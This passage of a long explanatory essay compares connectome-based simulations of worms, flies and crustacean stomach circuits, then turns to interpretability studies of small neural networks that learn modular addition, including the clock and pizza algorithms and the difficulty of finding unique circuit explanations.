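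Part of the explanation is that worm neurons also communicate outside their wiring by releasing neuropeptides, small molecules that drift through the fluid between cells and affect any neuron with the right receptor. In mutant worms that can't release these molecules normally, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the laser stimulated it. Three types of neuron that should not have responded, according to the wiring, responded strongly in normal worms but weakly or not at all in the mutants. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only through neuropeptides.

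*TWISP*, which describes the engineered worm, reports that stimulating a neuron called AIY activates the AIM neurons, although no known connection joins them directly. The signal could have travelled through a third neuron, so this surprising response does not necessarily require a chemical explanation.

The experiment also had limitations that may have made the wiring seem less predictive than it is. The worms were held still, and even when free they moved much more slowly than normal worms. The simulation's assumptions about timing may also be wrong. Wiring also varies between worms. Lichtman reports that when he and his colleagues mapped several genetically identical worms, about 40% of the connections between neurons appeared in only one animal. Most of these were very weak, and the strong connections were present in every worm. Still, a map made from a few worms would not perfectly predict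 the average responses of 113 others, even if each worm's wiring fully determined its activity.

Randi and colleagues found that their measurements predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring or the simulation did. Modellers now check their models against these measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* repeats the experiment in simulation for the neurons that control crawling, and compares the resulting map with the measured one. But even a perfect list of which neurons affect which would not show what any neuron is for, as was true of the transistors on the games chip.

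Bing Brunton, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, told Carroll that she had been sceptical of connectomes for years. She now thinks the worm is an unusually hard case because it uses many chemical signals, relies on the stretching of its soft body to coordinate its movements, and has some neurons that handle several senses at once. She expects the fly's wiring to be more informative because the fly has jointed limbs and many neurons of each type. Her reasons overlap with Seung's.

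### Predicting which neurons make a fly feed

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated this using about 127,400 neurons from a map of the fly's central brain. They gave every neuron the same simple rules. Its voltage rises when it receives excitatory signals, falls when it receives inhibitory ones and otherwise leaks back towards its resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

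Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, later reused the model and set out its equations. If *v* is the voltage and *g* is the input from synapses, then

τₘ d*v*/d*t* = *v*₀ − *v* + *g*

τₛ d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

The resting voltage *v*₀ is −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires at −45. The constants τₘ (20 milliseconds) and τₛ (5 milliseconds) set how quickly the voltage and the input fade, respectively. When a neuron with *n* synapses onto this one fires, *g* rises by *n* × 0.275 millivolts if the synapses are excitatory and falls by the same amount if they are inhibitory.

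Suppose one excitatory spike arrives through 100 synapses. It raises *g* by 27.5 millivolts, but *g* decays so quickly that the voltage *v* rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, which would take a single spike through about 160 synapses, or several spikes close together.

The map supplied each *n*, and software predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The other values came from earlier research, except for 0.275, which Shiu and colleagues chose so that sugar would activate MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest part of the proboscis. The model's response to sugar is therefore not a prediction, but it also depends on the connection strengths. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real strengths, but in only 1 of 100 after they shuffled them.

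Their best test was a screen of 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. They simulated activating each type to predict whether MN9 would fire. Then they activated the same types in real flies with light and watched whether the proboscis lifted.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 | 91 |

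The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but always predicting "no" would have been right 87% of the time. Its positive predictions are more impressive, because 10 of the 11 were correct when only 14 of the 106 types lifted the proboscis. It missed the other four.

The model did less well at predicting which neurons a fly needs for a normal response to sugar. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond and that eight can activate MN9. Five of the ten are necessary for a normal response, but the model predicted that silencing would have a substantial effect for only three of them.

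Some of the failures have likely explanations. Phantom, one of the ten types, inhibits another inhibitory neuron, which in a real fly probably reduces inhibition of the feeding circuit. In the model, every neuron is silent until excited, so there was no inhibition to remove. Another type, Usnea, has a strong effect in real flies but almost none in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it uses neuropeptides. When they reduced the activity in Usnea of a gene needed to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Usnea therefore probably relies on a signal that the wiring diagram omits, as in the worm.

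### A map of the visual system and a task

To tell which way something is moving, a fly has to compare the light at one point now with the light at a neighbouring point a moment ago. That comparison depends on how quickly each neuron responds, which a connectome doesn't show. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) therefore used training to determine those speeds and some other properties of neurons and synapses.

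Their model had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which left only 734 numbers unknown. They trained the model on short film clips, adjusting those numbers until it could detect how the picture was moving, and used no recordings from flies. Because different settings might do the task equally well, they trained 50 versions and studied the ten best.

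Researchers already knew whether each of 32 neuron types responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer. The median prediction of the ten models was correct for all 32, and the best single model was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons detect the direction of motion. Their predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

Lappalainen and colleagues also tested which of their assumptions mattered. Models with the real wiring but random values for the 734 numbers still predicted well which neurons prefer brightening or dimming, but predicted direction poorly. Models trained on the task with only a rough map, showing which types of neuron connect but not which individual cells do, also predicted the neurons' activity poorly. So the task and the detailed wiring were both necessary. The task came from the researchers, who chose motion because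 a century of research suggested that this part of the brain detects it.

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024), Seung tried to infer an unknown function from wiring. He used the connections of six types of neuron in the fly's visual system to predict that they help it recognise shapes by responding to the local orientation of what it sees. If experiments confirm this, the wiring diagram will have revealed what these cells are for, and not only how they perform a known function. But Seung already had the idea of a cell that responds to orientation, because David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found such cells in cats more than 60 years earlier.

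### How many neurons researchers would have to record

Training a network on a task doesn't always reveal how a circuit works, because networks with identical wiring can solve the same task with different internal activity. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar used one simulated network, the "teacher", to represent a brain whose wiring is known. A second network, the "student", had the same connections and connection strengths but started with different neuron properties, such as how strongly each neuron responds to a given input.

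When they trained the student only to produce the teacher's output, its internal activity often remained quite different from the teacher's. They then trained it to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons as well. With enough of these recordings, the rest of the student's neurons began to behave like their counterparts in the teacher. The number of recordings required depended mainly on how many independent patterns the network's activity contained, rather than on how many neurons it had. A large network in which most neurons' activity rises and falls together might need only a few recordings.

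Without the wiring, a network can match the recorded neurons and still be wrong about the others. The result therefore supports mapping the wiring, as long as researchers also record from some of the neurons. But the teacher was a simulation, and the student had the right kind of equations from the start. If a real circuit also used neuropeptides and the model had no equation for them, recording more neurons would reveal the mismatch but not correct it.

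### From a nerve cord to a walking rhythm

Insects have a nerve cord that does much of what a spinal cord does in people, including producing the rhythm of walking. Biologists had known for about a century that nervous systems can generate such rhythms without reflexes, but nobody had identified the cells responsible in a walking animal. Brunton told Carroll that when her colleague John Tuthill suggested simulating the fly's nerve cord from its connectome, she replied that it would never work.

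Their student Sarah Pugliese tried it anyway, simulating the 4,000 or so neurons that control the front legs. Without training the model, she found that they could produce a rhythm. She then removed neurons one at a time, keeping each change that left the rhythm intact. Brunton would have been pleased with a few dozen neurons, but only three remained, two that excite others and one that inhibits them.

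When Brunton described this work, nobody had tested the three neurons in a living fly, and she called the result a guess they had good reasons for. The team had tested another of the model's predictions, that activating a previously unstudied neuron from the brain would make a leg tap back and forth. When they activated it with a laser in a decapitated fly, the leg tapped. According to The Transmitter's *Long sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*, an independent team has used a connectome and light stimulation to find another circuit that may generate the rhythm.

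The three neurons are the best example so far of a wiring diagram leading people to a mechanism they hadn't already found. Even so, the researchers knew they were looking for a rhythm and could recognise one when the simulation produced it.

### Simulated flies with bodies

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, but its own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more modest. The team connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to a published model of a fly's body. Software trained to imitate real flies controlled the legs. The brain model influenced that software through a few neurons, and the team set by hand how strongly each one affected the body. The team also added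 Lappalainen and colleagues' model of vision, but it had little effect on the fly's behaviour.

Brunton and her colleagues responded with a model they called a digital sphinx. They connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements. The simulated body walked like a fly. "You can get behavior fidelity without any biological fidelity," Brunton said. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind the vision model, says that a random network might also have walked if it were connected to the body the way Eon connected its own. Philip Shiu, who leads engineering at Eon, agrees that the company's fly is not a full copy.

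The same problem affects *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which describes a controller that uses the fly's connectome as its architecture and learns to move a simulated body. The controller works without data on the number of synapses in each connection or whether the connection is excitatory or inhibitory. Because it ignores the difference between excitation and inhibition, it can't be working the way a fly does, though it may interest engineers.

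Minnick and colleagues avoided this difficulty by not training any part of their model. They used the map of a fly's brain and nerve cord from *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) and kept every value from Shiu's model. They connected the 172,433 neurons to a body by two fixed rules, one for the senses and one for movement. Twenty simulated flies then searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour and reached 95% of them. When Minnick and colleagues rewired the network but kept the number of connections each neuron had and whether those connections excited or inhibited, the flies reached 18%.

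The wiring clearly made a difference, but it contributed less to the navigation than those figures suggest. The movement rule itself sets the direction of each turn by comparing the odour on the fly's left and right. The network supplies only one number, the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance, which was 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the altered wiring. In a smaller test, Minnick and colleagues removed the brain region that produces this number, and the flies reached none of three sources. The same damaged flies reached all three after the number was replaced with a constant 1.44, so any circuit that constantly signalled "approach" would have done as well. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the connectome computes which way to turn.

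Their tests without the body reveal more about the wiring. They chose 15 pathways whose role in behaviour was already known, wrote down the criteria for success in advance, and activated each pathway. Seven met every criterion. Pathways that supplied at least 2% of a target neuron's input could generally activate it, and those that supplied 0.03% or less could not.

Several of the failures show what the map leaves out. One large neuron triggers a fly's escape jump, but in the model it couldn't activate the motor neuron for jumping. The map has only 13 chemical synapses between them, counting both sides of the body. Real flies also have electrical junctions there, which the map doesn't include. When Minnick and colleagues added a substitute for these junctions to the model, the pathway worked.

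In a real fly, a steering neuron called DNa02 shortens the steps on its own side, so the fly turns that way. In a model with no background activity, DNa02 instead increased the activity of the legs on that side, which turns the simulated body the other way. When Minnick and colleagues gave all the neurons some background activity without changing the wiring, DNa02 correctly lowered the activity on its own side. A neuron can't reduce the activity of neurons that are already silent, which is probably also why Shiu's model failed with Phantom.

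The simulated smell circuit did not reproduce the sparse code that the hashing account depends on. About 68% of the model's Kenyon cells fired for any odour, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly, so different odours had nearly the same tag. The simulated fly could learn to avoid an odour paired with punishment, but it learned this just as well when the punishment came without the odour. Minnick and colleagues lowered the share of cells firing to about 7% by reducing the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its original strength. The model therefore had the right connections but produced the wrong code until researchers who knew what the code should look like adjusted it.

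These simulations, from October 2026, model one of the most thoroughly mapped animals, but Minnick and colleagues still describe it as an open question how much of a nervous system's function follows from its wiring.

### One rhythm from many settings

Nobody can yet measure the electrical properties of every neuron in a fly, but researchers have come much closer with a group of about 30 neurons that controls the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Brunton mentioned a joke among neuroscientists that this is the only neural circuit anyone understands. Researchers had worked out most of its wiring by the 1980s.

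Part of it produces the pyloric rhythm, which moves food through a filter at the back of the stomach. Three groups of neurons fire in turn, about once a second, and most connections between the groups are inhibitory. A pacemaker group fires first and silences the other two. When it stops, the second group recovers first and fires. The third group then recovers and silences the second, and the pacemaker starts again.

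In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder asked how exact the circuit's settings have to be. They made 150 combinations of model neurons with different ion channels, the pores that let electric current into and out of a cell. They tried each combination with 135,000 sets of connection strengths, which gave 20,250,000 circuits. About 20% of these produced a rhythm with the three groups in the right order. About 450,000, or 2% of the total, also matched the timing measured in real lobsters. Some of these circuits had very different ion channels and connection strengths, yet produced almost the same rhythm.

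Marder's laboratory later found that real crabs also differ. The same identified neuron can have two to four times as much messenger RNA for a particular ion channel in one healthy animal as in another.

These results favour a higher-level explanation. The exact settings of one lobster's circuit would explain that lobster's rhythm but would be wrong for the next lobster. Describing the circuit as three groups that inhibit each other and recover at different speeds works for both. This description is also short enough to remember, and it can be used to predict what will happen if, for example, the third group recovers more slowly.

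The settings still matter, since 98% of the combinations failed to match a real lobster. A channel that is too strong may do no harm if another compensates for it. The settings matter more when conditions change. Marder and her colleagues found that crabs with similar rhythms at ordinary temperatures can lose them in different ways when the water gets too warm. Predicting how a particular crab would cope with heat would require details that the higher-level explanation omits.

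In their 2004 study, Prinz and her colleagues varied the strengths of the connections but kept the same plan of possible connections throughout, so their result doesn't count against wiring diagrams either. If anything, it suggests that a map could be useful without exact strengths.

### Several rhythms from one circuit

Experiments with neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons and synapses respond, are a greater problem for the idea that wiring is enough. In 1986 Robert Flamm and Ronald Harris-Warrick applied dopamine, serotonin and octopamine to the pyloric circuit of a spiny lobster. Each chemical produced a different version of the rhythm, changing which neurons were active or when they fired. In 1990 Patsy Dickinson, Charlotte Mecsas and Eve Marder showed that a neuropeptide can merge two of the stomach's rhythms into one.

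The wiring was the same before and after each chemical arrived. Someone with only the wiring diagram could list some of the rhythms the circuit might produce, but couldn't tell which one it was producing. Randi and colleagues describe neuromodulation as selecting from a "menu of possible latent circuits", and mention the crab as an example.

In this respect the crab's circuit is more like the games console than the mechanical adder. But a game cartridge can hold any program that fits, whereas a neuromodulator can only bring out a pattern that the circuit's cells and connections already allow. A larger map would also show the neurons that release the chemicals, but not when they do so. The phone argument is therefore right that the crab's wiring is compatible with several behaviours, but wrong that the wiring contains no procedure.

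### A running copy and an explanation

If researchers eventually added the electrical junctions, neuropeptides and background activity, and a simulated fly then did everything a real one does, they would have emulated the fly, as the games chip's simulator emulates the chip. They might still be unable to explain how the fly chooses between feeding and fleeing.

Lichtman makes a similar distinction between describing a brain and understanding it. For him, understanding something means having a compressed version of it that makes the details unnecessary. He suspects that brains may have no such version, because if there were a simpler way to do what a brain does, the brain would have been simpler. He compares the brain to a dictionary, which nobody can summarise without losing the words.

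That comparison works well for memories, since each one records something particular, but less well for mechanisms, because a complicated brain can have a simple explanation. The 450,000 successful lobster circuits all have the same short explanation, although each needs its full set of channels to run. A brain can also have extra parts that have little to do with the procedure, such as those that help it survive injury or cope with heat.

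Emulation can also help people find an explanation. Pugliese couldn't have removed thousands of neurons one by one from a living fly, but she could do it on a computer, and the circuit that remained was small enough to understand. She could easily run as many experiments as she wanted on the copy, but she had to come up with the question of how few neurons could keep the rhythm going.

The sphinx shows why copying behaviour isn't enough to find a fly's mechanism. An emulation must also produce the behaviour using the fly's own parts. If Pugliese had trained a network to imitate a fly's steps and then pruned it, she would have learned which parts of the trained network mattered, but those parts might have had nothing to do with flies.

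### Which biological details matter

Brunton tells her students that an engineer designing a roof needs to know how strong a beam is, but not the quantum mechanics of its atoms. She is sure that a model of the fly doesn't need every biophysical detail, but she doesn't know which details are crucial. Whittington and Dorrell distinguish details that constrain which algorithm a brain uses from details that only help carry it out. They tentatively suggest that ion channels, the branches of neurons, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and even the use of spikes usually have little influence on the algorithm. They expect neuromodulators to affect how a brain carries out its algorithm, but not which algorithm it uses.

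The lobster simulations support Whittington and Dorrell on ion channels, since many combinations of channels carried out the same procedure. The two researchers themselves suggest that having several overlapping kinds of channel helps neurons work at different temperatures.

Whether neuromodulators adjust an algorithm or select one depends on what counts as the algorithm. If it is "take turns by inhibiting each other", dopamine and serotonin only adjust its timing and determine which neurons take part. If each rhythm is a separate algorithm, they determine which one runs. Either way, working out what a crab's stomach is doing at a given moment requires knowing which neuromodulators are present. Whittington and Dorrell's evidence comes mainly from mammals' memory and planning regions, and they expect exceptions.

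Results from the fly's visual system suggest that the information needed about neurons depends on what is being predicted. Response speeds mattered little for predicting whether a neuron prefers brightening or dimming, but they matter for predicting which direction of motion it prefers, because detecting motion involves a delay.

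## Small neural networks trained to add: one task, several candidate algorithms

A map of a fly's brain leaves out electrical junctions, chemical signals and response speeds, so when a simulated fly behaves wrongly, the cause may be the missing measurements. In a small artificial neural network, researchers can read the strength of every connection and, if there are only a few thousand possible inputs, record every unit's activity for each one. If they still can't tell which algorithm the network uses, the problem isn't a lack of data. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in networks that learn clock arithmetic.

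### Addition on a dial

Eight hours after seven o'clock, a 12-hour clock shows three, because the hand passes twelve and starts again. Mathematicians write this as 7 + 8 = 3 (mod 12) and call 12 the modulus. For a modulus *n*, the answer to *a* + *b* is the remainder after dividing the ordinary sum by *n*. The numbers run from 0 to *n* − 1, so twelve o'clock counts as 0.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer that learned this task with a modulus of 113. Transformers are the type of network used for language models. This one represented each number by a list of 128 learned values, called an embedding. An attention layer combined the embeddings of the two inputs, and 512 simple units processed the result. The network then scored each of the 113 possible answers, and its output was the answer with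 the highest score.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest, so it had only memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

The trained network works in three steps:

1. It gives each number *a* an angle *wa*, which places the numbers on a circle. Here *w* = 2π*k*/*n*, and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. If *k* is 1, the numbers are in their usual order, as on a clock. The embedding contains the point's coordinates, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*).
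2. It adds the two angles by multiplying and adding coordinates:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. It scores each possible answer *c* by how closely its angle matches the total:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

For 7 + 8 on a 12-hour dial, with a frequency of 1, the scores are:

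| Possible answer | 3 | 2 or 4 | 1 or 5 | 0 or 6 | 7 or 11 | 8 or 10 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |

The right answer gets the highest score because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. The angle here is 2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*, so *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) has to be a multiple of *n*. Since *n* is 113, which is prime, and *k* is smaller than 113, this happens only when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, which makes *c* the right answer.

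One frequency would therefore be enough for a perfectly precise network, but the margin would be tiny. With 113 numbers on the circle, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network widens the margin by adding up the scores from five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by eight scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, that answer totals about 1.4, while the right answer totals 5.

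### Evidence that the network adds angles

Nanda and colleagues noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. They used a Fourier transform to break these patterns into waves and found that a few frequencies accounted for nearly all of the variation. Of the 512 units, 433 closely followed a simple formula containing one frequency. A sum of five cosines of the form in step 3 accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

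A formula can fit a network's activity without describing what the network does, so the researchers also intervened on the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the network's error fell by 70%. Replacing the activity of the 433 units with the values from the formulas left accuracy unchanged. These results are much stronger evidence than a correlation, such as the one between the games chip's transistors and the brightness of the screen.

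The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues detect progress that the network's answers did not show. They measured how well the network could do with only the five frequencies, and found that the circuit for adding angles formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network kept failing on new pairs. They attribute the sudden improvement afterwards to the removal of what the network had memorised.

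Even with complete data, though, researchers needed the right mathematics to see the pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes networks that also learned to *multiply* on a dial. Researchers first applied the usual Fourier transform, which showed a jumble of all frequencies and suggested that the networks used a less understandable method. The jumble disappeared when researchers reordered the numbers.

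With a modulus of 7, for example, the numbers 1 to 6 are all powers of 3:

| Power of 3 | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ | 3⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (mod 7) | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

To multiply 6 by 5 modulo 7, one can write them as powers of 3, 3³ and 3⁵, and add the exponents. On a six-hour dial, 3 + 5 is 2, and 3² is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, as does 30. When researchers order the numbers by exponent, the network's activity again consists of a few clean waves, because this ordering turns multiplication into addition on a circle. Researchers had the weights and activity all along but lacked the idea of looking at exponents, much as Green lacked the idea of a hash table.

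### Averaging two points instead of adding angles

Other networks add on a dial by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with a modulus of 59 and gave the name "clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had found. Some of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained also placed the numbers on circles, but then took the point halfway between the two inputs. They called this method the "pizza" because it uses the inside of the circle.

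On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5. Both pairs add up to 6. The pair 8 and 10 also gives 6, because 18 wraps around to 6, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from the line the midpoint is on. Each answer has two opposite slices of the pizza, which are wide enough to allow for small errors.

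This follows from a trigonometric identity. The midpoint is

½(cos *wa* + cos *wb*, sin *wa* + sin *wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The last bracket depends only on the sum of the two numbers and gives the direction of the line. The factor in front depends only on their difference. Its absolute value is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and when the factor is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre.

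The network still has to treat the two sides alike and double the angle, since the line is at half the angle of the answer. It can do both with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is always within 0.2 of cos 2*t*. These networks can compute absolute values easily. Each unit passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into 0, so the outputs of two units, one receiving *x* and the other −*x*, add up to |*x*|. The clock algorithm has to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's, which attention can do more easily.

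The two methods give different scores:

- clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

For the right answer, the shared part equals 1. The clock's score is then the same for every pair, whereas the pizza's score falls as the two inputs get farther apart. On a 12-hour dial, with a frequency of 1, four pairs that add up to 6 score as follows:

| Pair | Hours apart | Clock's score for 6 | Pizza's score for 6 |
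|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference by comparing how much the right answer's score varied among pairs whose numbers were the same distance apart with how much it varied among all pairs. A low ratio means that distance explains most of the variation, as the pizza method predicts. The ratio was 0.17 for one network and 0.85 for another. When they kept only one circle at a time in the first network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75%.

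They also measured how the score responded to small changes in each input's embedding. A network that only averages the embeddings should respond the same way to changes in either one. The two responses were 99% similar in the suspected pizza network and 33% similar in the suspected clock network.

The distance test uses only the network's scores and doesn't require looking inside it. It resembles timing searches to tell a sorted list from a hash table. But the final answers alone would not have distinguished the two networks, since both were always right.

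The pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums, but all their midpoints are at the centre. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but near-opposites cause almost the same difficulty. The pizza network got only 33% of its answers right with a single circle. With its three main circles combined, it got 99.7% right, because the circles have different frequencies and numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

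Zhong and colleagues could influence which method a network learned by changing how much it could use attention. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the clock and those with weak attention the pizza, while some in between may have combined the two. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis. So the two methods they explained may cover only a minority of the networks they trained.

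### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They draw an analogy with breadth-first search, which explores a network by visiting all of a point's neighbours before moving on to the neighbours' neighbours. One programmer may keep track of the points still to be visited in a linked list and another in a queue. The compiled code could look very different, but both programs would use breadth-first search.

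Their proposed algorithm is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets people replace one calculation with several smaller ones. To find 7 + 8 on a 12-hour dial, one can separately work out the answer's remainder when divided by 3, which is 0, and when divided by 4, which is 3. On the dial, 0, 3, 6 and 9 meet the first condition and 3, 7 and 11 meet the second, so the answer is 3, the only number that meets both.

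A prime modulus can't be split in this way, but waves can define looser groups. With a modulus of 11 and a frequency of 4, the numbers appear round the circle in the order 0, 3, 6, 9, 1, 4, 7, 10, 2, 5, 8. A unit that responds most strongly when the answer is 0 also responds to the neighbouring answers, 3 and 8. At a frequency of 1, a similar unit responds to 10, 0 and 1. Both units respond most strongly to 0, so adding their outputs picks it out. McCracken and colleagues proved that if units follow simple waves, the first layer of any such network favours loose groups of this kind that contain the right answer.

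The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose *m* frequencies are chosen at random, and the right answer has to beat every other by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score, with probability at least ρ. McCracken and colleagues proved that this is achieved if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a 10% margin and an even chance of success, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59, and seven are enough for a modulus of 3,481 (59²). The number of frequencies grew this slowly in both the clock and pizza networks that were trained.

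They also tested the account by replacing units' activity with fitted waves. Many networks of one to four layers kept 100% accuracy, although later layers of the transformers needed more complicated waves than the first. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding use about *n*/2 frequencies. Adding layers or a learned embedding reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

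Whether the clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how much detail the description includes:

| Description | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| What it computes | The remainder of *a* + *b* | The same |
| General strategy | Combine votes from waves of several frequencies | The same |
| How it combines two inputs | Adds their angles | Averages their positions |
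| Connection strengths | Particular to this network | Particular to this network |

The choice of description still matters, because each one predicts different things. We can predict how many frequencies a larger dial will require without knowing whether a network uses the clock or the pizza. But we need to know which it uses to predict which sums it will get wrong when damaged, because only the pizza has trouble with opposite numbers. The general claim that these networks add using waves could also have been false, since a network that had memorised all 12,769 sums would compute the same thing without them.

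### Several explanations of one network

The clock and pizza algorithms usually occur in different networks, and tests can tell them apart. The problem is harder when several explanations fit the same network. Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the evidence rules out the alternatives.

Suppose a network has to turn on a light when exactly one of two switches, A and B, is up. The network has four internal units, and the light comes on if their effects add up to at least 1.

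| Unit | Active when | Effect when active |
|---|---|---|
| P | A is up and B is down | +1 |
| Q | B is up and A is down | +1 |
| R | At least one switch is up | +1 |
| S | Both switches are up | −1 |

An investigator could remove units to look for a smaller circuit that does the same job. Of the 16 possible sets of units, counting the empty one, six control the light correctly. The smallest two have two units each. P and Q together turn on the light if A alone or B alone is up. R and S together turn it on if at least one switch is up but not both. These procedures are different but give the same results, and the circuits are the same size, so preferring the simpler circuit doesn't help choose between them.

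Each circuit also has several interpretations because the investigator can decide whether activity in a unit stands for 1 or 0, as with the device that was both an AND gate and an OR gate. There are four ways to do this for R and S, each giving a different logical rule for turning on the light. The same is true of P and Q, so the two smallest circuits alone give this tiny network eight explanations.

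In 2025, researchers studied this problem in networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. They also started with an algorithm and looked for parts of the network that matched its steps. To test a match, they copied part of the network's internal state from one input to another and checked whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. More than one algorithm could pass this test perfectly, and a single algorithm could match several parts of the same network equally well.

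Interventions can still rule out many explanations. In the light network, suppose only A is up and the investigator switches off R. If the network relied on R and S alone, the light would go out, but P keeps it on. If the investigator switches off P instead, R keeps the light on. The intact network runs both procedures at once, so neither two-unit circuit fully explains it. An investigator who tested each circuit only in isolation would have missed this.

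Nanda and colleagues' network correctly answered thousands of sums it hadn't seen in training, so it can't have been using a memorised list of the training answers. But this test can't distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, since both work on new sums.

Some researchers respond that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it lets people predict what the network will do and change it as intended. That is reasonable when the competing explanations agree about every case that matters, as the AND and OR descriptions do. It is riskier when they disagree about cases nobody has tried. An engineer who believed that the light network used only P and Q might remove R as unnecessary, and the light would still work. But removing S would leave the light on when both switches were up. Anyone who needs a single explanation could require it to meet several independent criteria,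 though more than one explanation may still meet them all.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Checking every set of units is easy for the light network and impossible for larger ones. A layer of 512 units has 2⁵¹² possible subsets, a number with 155 digits. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether any method could avoid this exhaustive search.

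They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the network's output for one particular input. An investigator can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it, but no known method can find one in a manageable time for all large networks. Most computer scientists think no such method exists. The problem is probably harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. A circuit can match the network on a set of test inputs and differ from it on others, and investigators can't expect a general shortcut for ruling this out.

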